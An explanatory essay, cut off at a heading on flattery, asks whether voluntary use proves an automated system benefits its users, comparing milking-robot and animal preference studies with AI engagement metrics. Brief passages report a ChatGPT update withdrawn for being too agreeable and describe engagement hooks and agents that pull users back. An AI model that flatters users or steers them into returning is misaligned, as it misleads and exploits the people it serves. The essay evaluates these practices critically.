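# Does voluntary use show that an automated system serves its user's interests?

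## What voluntary use is taken to show

Use of an automated system is voluntary if no one forces it at the moment it happens. A person who opens a chatbot uses it voluntarily, and so does a cow that walks into a milking robot without a farmer driving her in. People who design and sell such systems often treat voluntary use as evidence that the system serves its user's interests. A company can collect this evidence within hours by counting return visits, whereas measuring how a year of chatbot use affects someone's health, skills or friendships takes at least a year.

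Animal welfare researchers have worked on the same inference since the early 1970s. Because animals cannot answer questions, researchers let them choose between options, then debated for decades what the choices meant. The automatic milking system, a robot used in dairy farming, is an especially close parallel to a consumer product. Cows walk into it to be milked, usually without anyone herding them. They return several times a day, and the system's software counts their visits.

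Sellers of milking robots and chatbots draw similar conclusions from voluntary use. Lely, a Dutch maker of milking robots, tells farmers that a cow in a free-moving herd decides for herself when to eat, rest and give milk, and that this "improves her wellbeing". A manufacturer's representative told Holloway and Bear that the cow "takes control of her own destiny" (*Bovine and human becomings in histories of dairy technologies*). In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks but says it watches whether people return each day, week or month, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

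Set out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The user came to the system freely.
2. So the user prefers the system.
3. So the system is good for the user.

Each step in this argument depends on premises that usually go unstated. To know that use was voluntary, an evaluator needs a record that separates unforced visits from the rest. To infer preference from voluntary use, the evaluator must assume that the user had an alternative, was drawn by the system itself rather than by something attractive supplied with it, and was not acting out of duty or habit. Preference is also comparative, so a commuter who prefers a late, crowded bus to a ten-mile walk has not shown that the bus service is good.

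Inferring benefit from preference requires three further conditions. The user must have been able to foresee the drawbacks of using the system, including those that appear months later. The system must not have created the preference. Finally, getting what one prefers must either constitute well-being or tend to promote it.

OpenAI reasons that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want more from it and subscribe for the long term. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT has helped the people who subscribe, unless people rarely subscribe for other reasons. Lely's claim is slightly different, because having a choice might be good for a cow whatever she picks. Farmers with robots told Holloway and Bear that their cows had become quieter and more relaxed. These reports are more direct evidence of welfare than visit counts are, but they come from people who had bought the machines,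 and Holloway and Bear themselves regard the cows' freedom as very limited.

### How a milking robot works

Scientists in the Netherlands and Britain began work on milking robots in the 1980s, and Dutch farms installed the first commercial machines in 1992. Lactanet's *Automatic Milking System Facilities* (2025), a Canadian design guide, reports that nearly 25 per cent of Canadian dairy farms had fully robotic milking in 2021. In a conventional parlour, workers herd the cows in two or three times a day. A robot in or beside the barn is available around the clock, and one stall serves about 55 to 60 cows.

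The cow walks through a gate into the stall, where a scanner identifies her from a radio tag on her ear, collar or leg. The software then checks how long ago the robot last milked her, how much milk she is likely to have, and how far she is into her lactation, the period of milk production after calving. If she meets the criteria, she has what farmers call milking permission. The stall dispenses concentrate, the energy-rich feed that attracts cows to the machine, while a robotic arm cleans her teats, finds them and attaches the cups. If she came back too soon, the robot releases her unmilked. UW-Madison Extension's *Automatic Milking Systems Glossary* calls this a refusal, which newcomers may misread as the cow refusing to be milked.

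The software also flags a cow as overdue when she has gone too long without milking, and a person may then walk her to the robot, which makes her a "fetched cow". *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* (Szambelan, Busanello and colleagues, 2025) describes a Brazilian farm with two robots where a cow could be milked before the minimum interval had passed if her predicted yield was more than 8 to 10 kg.

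| Stage of lactation | Minimum interval, first-time mothers | Minimum interval, older cows | Overdue if still unmilked this long after permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 110 days | 5 hours | 6.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Middle | 6.5 hours | 7 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Last 90 days before next calving | 9.5 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |

Over one year the two robots logged 94,611 milkings from 130 cows, an average of 2.76 per cow per day. This average does not show how often cows chose to be milked, because gates on this farm steered cows with permission towards the robot on their way to the feed, and workers fetched overdue cows at 5 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m. Milkings peaked partly around those hours. Szambelan and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not distinguish cows that came on their own from cows that workers fetched.

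The software settings also affect the count. *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows* (Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne, 2022) describes a Belgian experiment with 39 grazing cows, in which the minimum interval between milkings was four hours for some cows and six for others. The four-hour cows averaged 2.26 milkings and 0.93 refusals a day, and the six-hour cows averaged 2.13 and 1.23. Overall, about one visit in three ended in a refusal. The researchers had matched the groups for age, stage of lactation and yield, so the difference is probably weak evidence of how much the cows liked the robot.

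Estimates of how many cows need fetching vary by source and by the period covered. Goldsmith, in *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems*, cites one study that found about 4 per cent of the herd per robot per day and surveys that ranged up to 25 per cent. On a Tennessee farm, 5 per cent of the herd appeared on the fetch list on any given day, but 80 per cent appeared at least once in seven months, so most cows there used the robot voluntarily on most days and sometimes had to be fetched. Lame and sick cows appear on the list more often than healthy ones, and a farmer can shorten the list at any time by raising the threshold for fetching.

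Farmers also train cows to make voluntary visits. They bring newly calved cows to the robot several times a day at first, and most cows adapt in four to seven days. Goldsmith, in *Best Practices for Fetching Cows in Automatic Milking Systems*, says the goal is to coach cows to come independently, and warns that a cow fetched at the same hours every day may wait for the person. A visit in the third week still counts as voluntary because nobody forces the cow to make it.

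The robot does not record what happens outside its gate. For *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system*, Solano, Halbach and colleagues (2022) filmed 40 cows in a Wisconsin barn for two days. The cows waited an average of about an hour and a half a day, although designers of free-flow systems tend to assume that cows wait very little because each can choose when to be milked. One cow waited under five minutes and another more than five hours. Of 482 visits to the waiting area, 188 ended without the cow entering the robot. Some of those cows may only have been standing about, but others had probably given up or lost their place to a stronger animal, and none of the 188 visits would show in a count of robot visits.

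### What AI products record

Engagement is the usual name for measured use of a product. It covers the number of sessions, time spent, return visits, retention (the share of users still active after a set period) and approving ratings such as a thumbs-up. Companies compare versions of a product in randomised experiments, giving different users different versions to see which one raises the chosen measure.

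*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts engagement with new versions of a conversational assistant at Meta before any user meets them. The team built it because an experiment takes seven days to produce results and the company has more candidate versions than slots to test them. They labelled each logged exchange by whether the user started a new session within six hours of the old one ending, then trained a language model to predict that label from the conversation so far and the assistant's reply. To assess a candidate, the team runs it and the current version on the same 4,832 test cases and compares their average predicted scores. A formula then combines the difference with three other features, including whether the candidate is in a higher or lower tier of model capability, to forecast the seven-day change in engagement.

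In eight later experiments, comprising 113 comparisons, the forecast reached an F1 score of 81.1 per cent. F1 combines how often the forecast's calls were right with how many real effects it caught. The forecast never called a significant change in the wrong direction. The six-hour score alone reached an F1 of 34.3 per cent and got the direction wrong 31 times, always in comparisons between versions from different capability tiers. So a prediction of return within six hours and a measurement of engagement over seven days can move in opposite directions, even though both belong to the same family of measures. Li and colleagues did not test the label separately from the model that predicts it, so the errors could come from either.

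Li and colleagues say that none of this measures welfare, since a return within six hours looks the same whether the user came back because the assistant had been useful or because it had not. They want the score to decide only which candidates get an experiment, never which ones the company launches. Even with that restriction, a version that served people well but brought them back less often might never get an experiment, and nobody would learn what it would have done. They concede that the method can discard candidates that would have helped users.

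Time spent is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also admits that in 2025 it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and says it now wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. Users may stay longer because they are absorbed or because the product is failing them, and may leave sooner because it worked or because they are bored. Time spent therefore needs interpretation before it can be evidence for or against the claim that a system serves its user's interests.

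### From use to preference

Economists have a formal way to infer preference from use. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they could work from purchases alone, without any measure of satisfaction. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* when a different basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*). Because she could have bought *y* instead, her choice reveals a preference for *x*. To be consistent, she must not then buy *y* on another day when she could have afforded *x*. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from someone's choices.

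The observer in this story knows the prices and the rejected basket. A usage log records only what the user chose. It shows that someone opened a chatbot at nine in the evening, but not whether the alternative was a friend, a search engine, a doctor with a three-week waiting list or no one at all.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that people choose for many reasons, and their own welfare is only one of them. Another is what he called commitment, where someone knowingly takes an option that leaves them worse off than another they could have had, for instance because they think it right. An economist who defines preference as whatever people choose, and then uses preference as a measure of welfare, will count that sacrifice as a gain. A teacher who dislikes her school's AI marking tool may still use it every day so that her colleagues don't get stuck with extra work, and her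 usage log may look just like that of a teacher who loves it.

Choice still has some value as evidence. What people order for lunch, for example, tells us something about what they like. But the inference is safest when the stakes are small, the options are familiar and nobody else is involved, and much of the use that AI developers care about does not meet these conditions. Cows are a simpler case in this respect, since they presumably do not visit the robot for the sake of other cows.

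### What "good for the user" can mean

User welfare is how well the user's life goes, and people have long disagreed about what makes a life go well. In *Preference and Motivation Testing*, a review of the animal research, Fraser and Matthews (1997) work with two components of welfare, feelings and biological functioning. Philosophers writing about people usually discuss two further accounts, one based on satisfied preferences and the other on objective goods.

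If welfare is a matter of feelings, a system is good for its user when it brings comfort, contentment or pleasure and prevents pain, fear and frustration. Voluntary use is reasonable evidence of this, because animals and people mostly go where they feel better. However, it reflects only how they feel when they choose, which may differ from how they feel afterwards.

Choice is a weaker guide to biological functioning, meaning freedom from disease, injury and malnutrition. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but they generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at concentrations that injure or kill them, presumably because their species never evolved a way to detect these substances.

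On the satisfied-preference account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This allows an almost direct inference from what people prefer to what benefits them, which is part of the account's appeal to economists. But most of its defenders count only the wants a person would keep if they were well informed and thinking clearly, and usage data do not show which wants those are.

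According to an objective-goods account, things such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Someone who hands all her writing to an assistant and slowly loses the ability to write could be worse off on this account, even if she is happy with the arrangement. The usual objection is that someone has to decide which goods belong on the list.

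An evaluator can assess user welfare without settling this dispute. The assessment can include feelings, health and abilities, and the success of aims that the user endorses on reflection. These will often agree. When they don't, the evaluator should say which of them the usage data are supposed to indicate, because the data may support one and not another.

### Asking animals

The proposal to consult animals about their own housing came out of a British parliamentary inquiry, the Brambell Committee, which reported on the welfare of intensively farmed animals in 1965. In an appendix, committee member W. H. Thorpe, who studied animal behaviour, suggested that scientists could "ask" animals which conditions they preferred. His example, as Fraser and Matthews recount, was a chance observation from Kenya. In 1964 a team had caught some African buffalo, kept them in pens, and then released them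 into Nairobi National Park. The buffalo kept coming back at nightfall and trying to get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought their behaviour was a legitimate answer because they had lived under several sets of conditions.

The buffalo may have chosen the pens because they preferred them to open country, or because they feared a strange place that smelled of lions. Later experiments showed how much familiarity can matter. Hens raised in cages at first chose a cage over an outdoor run, but a few minutes' experience of the run was enough to change that choice.

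The first preference test on a farm-welfare question followed in 1973. A preference test offers an animal two or more options and records which it chooses. The Brambell Committee had condemned the fine hexagonal "chicken wire" used for cage floors because it thought hens could not grip it well, and had recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. Hughes and Black housed hens in cages with a different floor in each half and measured how long the birds spent on each side. The hens had no strong preference but tended to favour the chicken wire.

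This result rightly became a standard caution against experts who assume they know what animals like. But the committee's claim was about feet, which is a matter of functioning, and how the hens spent their time could not show whether chicken wire damages feet. A small difference in time also does not show how much the hens cared.

Time spent and choices made can even suggest different preferences. In work published in 1977, Marian Dawkins gave hens free access to battery cages and larger pens for twelve hours, and they spent a considerable part of the time in the cages. When she had hens choose in a T-shaped maze between five minutes in a cage and five minutes in an outdoor run, they tended to choose the run. Using minutes in an app to measure preference raises a similar problem.

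Ian Duncan published the best-known early criticism in 1978, and it applies directly to return visits. Some farmers used trap-nests, boxes that a hen can enter to lay but cannot leave until a handler releases her. She may spend hours inside without food, water or company. Hens kept using the nests, but Duncan argued that this did not show that they were indifferent to confinement, or even that they tolerated it to get a nest. A hen looking for somewhere to lay acts on what she wants at that moment, and the hours in the trap may not affect her decision. He added that animals often choose an immediate reward over an equal or larger one later. The criticism has less force for people, who foresee more than hens do, but it still has some.

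In response to the criticism, researchers moved from short trials to days or weeks of continuous monitoring, began to measure how hard an animal would work for an option, and came to treat the link between preference and welfare as a separate question. Fraser and Matthews argue that an animal's choices are often a reliable guide to its welfare, provided that the experiment has measured the preference properly, the animal can perceive and understand what is at stake, and the animal does not have to weigh a benefit now against a harm later.

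Asking when choice reveals welfare is more useful than asking whether it does, because an evaluator can investigate the conditions one at a time. For an AI system, the evaluator would find out what else users could have done, which part of the product draws them, and who uses it more or less than others. The evaluator would also measure what users would give up to keep access and compare their choices with separate evidence about their health, mood and ability. Some harms will appear only after a delay, and by then the product may have changed what its users want.

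## Establish what the user could have chosen instead

A choice shows only which of the available options someone preferred. Hughes and Black's hens slightly preferred chicken wire, but they were choosing only between cage floors, and hens prefer a floor with litter to bare wire. An evaluator who has only a usage log does not know what else the user could have chosen.

### How a preference test sets up the options

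In an animal experiment, the researcher builds the alternatives and so knows what the animal rejected. Fraser and Matthews describe an apparatus for mice that Blom and colleagues published in 1992. Passageways connect a central cage to four test cages. Light detectors in the passageways record each crossing, and a video camera records what the mouse does when it arrives. A mouse that dislikes one cage can leave at any hour and try another, and every cage is the same short walk away. Consumer software rarely makes the alternatives equally easy to reach. One assistant may open with a button on the phone, while its rivals need a download, an account and a password.

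The same pattern of choices can have several explanations. Nicol noticed in 1986 that hens offered a range of cage sizes always spent some time in the sizes they liked less. The birds may have differed from one another, their preferences may have changed over time, or they may have been checking on their surroundings. A researcher can separate these explanations by following individual birds. Following individual users is similarly useful when an assistant handles 80 per cent of its users' queries, since four users in five might rely on it for everything, or every user might go elsewhere for one task in five.

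### Three sources of false results

An apparent preference may only reflect familiarity. Dawkins's caged hens needed only a few minutes in an outdoor run to stop choosing the cage, but other animals take much longer. In an experiment that Phillips and colleagues published in 1996, sows lived for three weeks in an apparatus where they could choose between concrete, metal and plastic floors. They already knew concrete and strongly preferred it at first, but the preference faded over the weeks, so a researcher who stopped after the first few days would have recommended concrete. Fraser and Matthews suggest that the sows needed long practice before they could walk, lie down and get up confidently on the new surfaces.

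People who use a chatbot every day may have little recent experience of managing without one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. The researchers were mainly interested in social life, but an evaluator could use the same design and ask people at the end of the two weeks whether they would rather live with AI or without it.

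The design has two limits as a preference test. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded the people most attached to the product. They also gave up AI while their colleagues and classmates kept it, which may be quite different from living in a place where nobody has it.

The design of a test can also produce a preference. Two teams tested whether sows would rather give birth in a narrow space or a wide one, and got opposite answers. Baxter (1991) put four solid partitions in the middle of a large room to make three open-ended stalls, 550, 950 and 1,350 mm wide, and his sows used the narrowest most. Phillips and colleagues (1992) arranged three stalls, 450, 750 and 1,200 mm wide, around a central hub, and their sows strongly preferred the widest.

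Either result would have looked convincing alone. Baxter's stalls had solid side walls, so a narrow one hid the sow better. She could also walk straight through it, whereas a sow at the hub had to back out. Fraser and Matthews offer both differences as possible explanations without choosing between them. Dawkins's hens are a milder case of the same problem, since they seemed to prefer different housing in the maze than under free access.

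Even the action the animal has to perform can matter. Lagadic and Faure required hens to peck a key to enlarge their cage, although hens naturally peck for food and walk to reach new space. A hen that seldom pecks may not want more room, or she may not connect pecking with getting it. Software companies face a similar problem when they treat a renewed subscription as a choice, since some subscribers renew only because they could not find the cancellation page.

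Preferences also depend on circumstances. When Fraser first tested in 1985 whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete, the results were very inconsistent. Later experiments explained why. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw for foraging but hardly care about it while using a feeder or drinker. They rest on straw when the air is cool and avoid it when the air is warm. Sows want it much more just before giving birth, when they would normally build a nest. An average over all these situations would poorly describe what a pig wants in any of them. A monthly total of chatbot sessions has the same defect if a student welcomes the assistant the night before an exam but finds it a nuisance when writing to a friend.

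### When the robot stands between the cow and her feed

On a dairy farm with milking robots, gates determine what a cow can do instead of being milked. Under free traffic, she walks between the resting area and the feed as she likes and enters the robot only if she chooses to. Under forced traffic, she can get from the resting area to the feed only through the robot. Guided traffic lies between the two. UW–Madison Extension's *Automated Milking Systems Facility Design Considerations* describes a gate that detects which cows are due for milking and directs them into a holding area in front of the robot. Farmers call this area a commitment pen because a cow can leave it only through the robot. Under all three, she may walk into the robot without anyone herding her, so the visit looks voluntary.

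*Factors affecting cow behaviour in a barn* (Forsberg, 2008) compared the three arrangements one after another in a Swedish research barn with one robot and 45 to 50 cows. The more the gates restricted the cows, the more often the robot milked them, with averages ranging from 2.0 to 2.6 times a day. In the first experiment, workers had to fetch the cow for 26 per cent of milkings under free traffic but 1.7 per cent under guided traffic. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the cows liked the robot better under guided traffic.

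The cows' behaviour elsewhere in the barn suggests the opposite. As the gates became more restrictive, queues at the robot grew and meals fell from a high of 12.1 per cow per day to a low of 3.9. Cows spent 4 to 4.5 hours a day in the feeding area under forced traffic, compared with 5 to 6 hours under free traffic. Forsberg also followed five high-ranked and five low-ranked cows, and the low-ranked ones spent more time queuing.

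She tested the arrangements in sequence, so the cows' stage of lactation changed between them. The feed in the robot changed too. In the first experiment, the cows got 1.5 kg of concentrate per milking under free traffic and 0.5 kg under the other two arrangements. But the larger portion should have drawn more cows to the robot under free traffic, so it probably does not explain why fewer came.

Some cows don't visit a robot unless they are forced to. In *Behavior of Dairy-Cows Under Free or Forced Cow Traffic*, Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues (1998) used a simulated robot that gave out concentrate but did no milking. In two of their three experiments, cows seemed to visit more often on average under forced traffic. The difference was not statistically significant, and it arose because some cows never visited under free traffic but visited regularly under forced traffic.

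In a later Dutch experiment, described in *The influence of the accessibility of concentrate on the behaviour of cows*, Ketelaar-de Lauwere, Ipema and colleagues (1999) tried a compromise. They let 20 cows move freely between their beds and the forage. For three weeks the cows could reach a separate concentrate feeder only by going through the robot, and for another three weeks they could reach it from anywhere in the barn.

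| Daily average per cow | Feeder behind the robot | Feeder open to all |
|---|---|---|
| Milkings | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Visits to the feeder | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Minutes waiting at the feeder | 25 | 53 |
| Aggressive encounters at the feeder | 2.1 | 4.2 |

When cows had to pass through the robot to reach the feeder, milkings went up but visits to the feeder fell by about a third. The fall is more informative, because it suggests that the cows were reluctant to use the robot. Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including dislike of milking, dislike of the machine and reluctance to leave the herd. But the cows also waited and fought less under this restriction, and they ate about as much concentrate as before. An evaluator can therefore reject the visit count as evidence of preference without concluding that the arrangement is bad for the cows.

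Removing the gates does not guarantee that a cow can be milked when she likes. Many of the cows that Solano and colleagues filmed faced long waits even with free traffic. Hoard's Dairyman (2023) reported a nearly identical pattern of waiting in two pens with guided traffic, which suggests that crowding at the robot can matter as much as the route to it. In an article by Tamara Scully, Trevor DeVries, who studies dairy cattle at the University of Guelph, says he thinks both systems can work well with good management. He considers free traffic friendlier to cows, partly because timid cows may avoid a gate when a dominant cow is near it.

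### Defaults, mandates and switching costs

Software has gates too, and the most common is a default setting. Suppose a phone sends every search to an AI assistant before it shows any websites. A person who wanted the websites has to go past the assistant's answer, and the log still records a session with the assistant. To measure how much use depends on the default, the company could turn the assistant on for half of a random sample of users and off for the other half, and let everyone change the setting. If nearly everyone in both groups keeps the setting they were given, the default explains most of the use. If people who started with the assistant off seek it out and turn it on, they probably want it.

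Employees may appear to use a system voluntarily when their employer has left them no real alternative. If a firm tells staff to draft reports with its AI tool and counts how often they open it, each session may look voluntary because nobody is supervising it, even though the staff were told to use the tool. A manager can also remove the choice without an explicit rule, by setting deadlines that only someone using AI could meet. Better evidence would come from teams with no such rule or deadline, or from what the same people use for their own letters at home.

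Some people keep using a system because switching is difficult. Someone who has used one assistant for a year may have stored instructions, past conversations and prompts that work, and would lose some of these by moving to a rival. Retention can rise the longer people have been customers, even if the product has not improved, partly because dissatisfied users leave early and partly because leaving gets harder for those who remain. The company could offer a random sample of customers a free and complete transfer to a competitor and see how many accept. New users' choices are also informative, since these users have nothing to move.

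### When everyone else is using it

Sometimes other users create the pressure to use a product. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Its argument depends on what counts as the alternative to using the product.

Let *u*(1, *X*) be the benefit someone gets from using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and let *u*(0, *X*) be how she fares without it when the same share of others have it. If the price is *p*, economists usually measure her gain as

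*u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*).

This compares using the product with being left out while everyone else carries on. To find out whether the product's existence makes her better off, Bursztyn and colleagues compare it with a world in which nobody uses it:

*u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0).

The two measures agree if non-users don't care how many others use the product. If being left out hurts, the usual measure can be positive while the comparison with a world without the product is negative. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each person is better off using the product as long as others do, but would be even better off if everyone stopped.

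The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much students would need if the other participating students at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate. Students learned that this campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

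| Active users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required if the others were quitting too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share made worse off by the product's existence | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user in this sample. The same users would have paid an average of $24 to have it removed from the whole campus. Together, these averages imply that users considered being the only one without TikTok about $79 worse than nobody on campus having it. Nobody could learn this from usage logs, because students who wished the app did not exist still used it.

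Students might have answered carelessly because they doubted that a campus-wide shutdown would happen. They put its chances at about 45 per cent for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so disbelief probably did not produce the result. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps and found that the value of the product's existence was large and positive, so the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies is unlikely to have been responsible. The comparison is weaker evidence against disapproval of social media in particular, since hardly anyone minds if other people use maps.

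The students' explanations support the idea of a trap. In their summary *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues report that users who wanted the platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, though some mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. The researchers add that a company can raise demand by making life worse for non-users, for instance by widening the divide between account holders and everyone else. A new feature that did this would increase use even if it left no user better off.

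General-purpose AI tools usually have no feed of friends' posts, but competition can have a similar effect. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60 per cent higher when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did. In follow-up experiments, higher use by others did not raise parents' opinion of the technology's quality. This counts against the most natural benign explanation, that parents took other families' use as a sign that the technology was good.

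The researchers also told a random half of the parents about an experiment in which high-school students who had used AI freely for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but were willing to pay almost exactly as much as before, so a company that counted subscriptions would not have detected their worry. Yet 57 per cent of them said they would prefer a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. The parents were choosing for their children rather than for themselves, so their answers are only indirect evidence about what the teenagers wanted.

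An alternative may also get worse because people have left it. Programmers used to take many of their questions to Stack Overflow, a public forum where other programmers answer them. Each person who asks a chatbot instead leaves the forum with one fewer question and perhaps one fewer person to answer the next. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* models this process mathematically. The original paradox is that opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer. In the AI version, each user does best to choose the chatbot once the forum has weakened, yet all of them would have been better off if the chatbot had never existed. The model shows only that this can happen, not that it has happened to programmers. Still, the possibility is a reason for an evaluator to compare the chatbot with the forum as it was before people left, as well as with what remains.

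### Activity that no user chose

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, so their activity may not reflect a choice the user made at the time. Suppose a user connects her email account to an agent and lets it write to people without asking her first. If it sends twelve emails one night, her last decision may have been to connect the account three weeks earlier. The emails are evidence of how the agent works, but they add no new evidence of what she prefers.

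An agent can also bring the user back, for example by pausing halfway through a purchase until she opens the app to approve it. A log that does not record who started each session mixes these visits with the ones she chose to make, just as the Brazilian milking records combined fetched cows with those that came on their own. The evaluator should separate what the user started from what the agent started. The user's own decisions are fewer but more useful. They include giving the agent a new task, extending its permissions, undoing what it did and switching it off.

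### Comparisons an evaluator should run

A university that wants to know whether students prefer an AI writing tutor should offer them a real alternative, such as sessions with a human tutor that are about as easy to get. Comparing the AI tutor with no help at all would reveal little about their preferences. Students may also feel they must keep up with each other, so the university should ask whole classes whether they would rather everyone had the AI tutor or nobody did.

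Students need enough experience with both kinds of tutor before their choices count. Each could spend several weeks with one and then several weeks with the other, in random order. A few days would probably be too short, given how long the sows took to stop preferring concrete. The trial should include a week when essays are due and a week when they are not.

The university should then measure the choice in more than one way. Fraser and Matthews call this constructive replication, which means repeating the main features of an experiment with somewhat different methods. The university could give students open access to both tutors for a month, record which they use, and then have them pick one for the following month. If students open the AI tutor more often but pick the human, the usage figures may mostly reflect how quickly the AI tutor opens, and the university should not report them as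 a preference.

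## Find out which part of the system draws the user

Even when users have a fair alternative, they may choose a system for something that comes with it. A cow that enters a milking robot is milked and also gets a portion of concentrate, but the log records only her visit. The feed is an attached reward, meaning an attractive extra that the supplier could remove while still providing the service. If cows come mainly to eat, a farmer can learn very little from their visits about whether they like being milked.

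### Cows with and without the feed

In *Relative motivations of dairy cows to attend a voluntary automatic milking system* (1997), Prescott, Mottram and Webster mentioned two reasons a cow might seek milking. A full udder may be uncomfortable, and she may transfer to the machine an urge to suckle her calf. If either motive were strong enough, the robot would not need to offer feed to attract cows. The same researchers tested this in four small experiments, reported in *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed* (1998).

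In the first two experiments, cows chose between being milked and not being milked in a Y-maze, a passage that forks into two arms. Six of the cows gave about 34 litres of milk a day and six gave about 14. Each cow chose five times a day, three and a half hours apart. Over the last three days of each part, the high-yielding cows chose milking an average of 3.3 times a day and the low-yielding cows 2.1 times. A cow choosing at random would have averaged 2.5, so neither group was far from indifferent on average. But the number of milkings ranged from none to five a day.

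In the third experiment, six high-yielding cows chose between a milking and 0.33 kg of concentrate. They took the concentrate every time. A choice like this shows which option the cows preferred but not how strongly, so they could still have valued milking quite highly.

In the last experiment, the researchers switched to a working robot, which 12 cows could visit for 15 hours a day. They compared the cows' visits with and without concentrate in the robot.

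| Average milkings chosen per cow per day (range) | No feed in the robot | Feed in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Six high-yielding cows | 1.2 (0 to 4.1) | 4.0 (0.3 to 6.6) |
| Six low-yielding cows | 0.8 (0 to 3.6) | 1.6 (0 to 5.6) |

High-yielding cows chose to be milked four times a day when the robot gave them feed, but only three-tenths as often when it didn't. A farmer who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the cows liked the robot. Low-yielding cows were also milked more often with feed, but the increase was not statistically significant. They got only 2 kg of concentrate a day, against 4 kg for the high-yielding cows, so their weaker response may reflect the smaller ration.

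Because the cows and the robot stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the feed fairly well. It is much less informative about differences between cows, because with six animals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of milk yield. At least one cow chose 4.1 milkings a day without feed, slightly more than the average high-yielding cow chose with it. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the motivation to be milked is weak overall, but that individual cows may find milking either rewarding or unpleasant.

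Milking may still benefit the cows that come to eat. A cow that visits for the concentrate leaves with an emptier udder, and if the pressure was bothering her, she is better off. But the experiments remove one argument for this benefit, so anyone who claims it needs other evidence, such as the condition of the cows' udders. Higher yield would not be enough, because the 10 to 15 per cent more milk that farmers can get by milking three or more times a day is a gain for the farmer.

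### When one reward hides another

A companion experiment, *Effect of food type and location* (1998), seems at first to contradict these results. Fourteen cows had to walk through a robot to get from their bedded area to a feeding area, and the robot milked any cow last milked more than four hours earlier. In each of three eight-day periods, half the cows also got 1 kg of concentrate in the stall when the robot milked them. The concentrate did not affect how often they visited the robot or were milked.

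A snack on the way probably gave these cows little further reason to come because they always had food waiting on the far side of the robot. An evaluator who tested only the snack would have wrongly concluded that food did not matter.

The researchers also changed which food lay beyond the robot. With forage there instead of concentrate, visits rose from 4.1 to 6.0 a day, but milkings rose only from 2.4 to 2.6. The number of times a cow walked through without being milked therefore doubled, from 1.7 to 3.4 a day. The cows were using the robot to get to the forage. A count of visits alone would not have shown this, or that the cows spent less time eating forage (209 minutes a day instead of 289) and tended to spend less time lying down.

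### The same test for an AI product

Suppose a company offers students an assistant that comments on their essays. The evaluator first lists everything a student gets from it. The corrections and suggestions are the service. The student may also get praise, a warm tone, a badge for using the assistant five days in a row, and a question at the end of each reply that invites another message.

Praise is the hardest of these to classify. Telling a student that her second paragraph works is useful feedback if it does work. A reasonable test is whether removing an item would make the comments less accurate or less complete. Removing honest praise would, but removing the badge would not.

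The company then randomly assigns students to a version without the badge, without the closing question, or without either. The last group is necessary because, as with the cows, one reward may keep people coming when another is removed. The students should be new to the assistant, since people who lose a badge they were proud of may leave out of annoyance. If use falls without the badge but the essays of those who remain improve as much as before, much of the use was for the badge. If use hardly changes, the students probably came for the comments or another reward the company has not yet removed.

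Another useful test is to keep the reward and weaken the service. Ketelaar-de Lauwere's simulated robot was an accidental example, since cows visited it although it never milked them. A company should not secretly give students bad advice, but it could run a short study with volunteers who know that the quality of the comments will vary. If the volunteers use a poor version as much as a good one, either they are not using it for the comments or they cannot tell which comments are good.

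Some features come in degrees, so a researcher can vary their strength instead of removing them. One way to do this is with neural steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a direction associated with some trait, by an amount the researcher chooses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applies this method to relationship-seeking, which includes jokes, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. By comparing several strengths, an evaluator can find out whether a little warmth attracts people as much as a lot.

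### Flattery that passed the user tests

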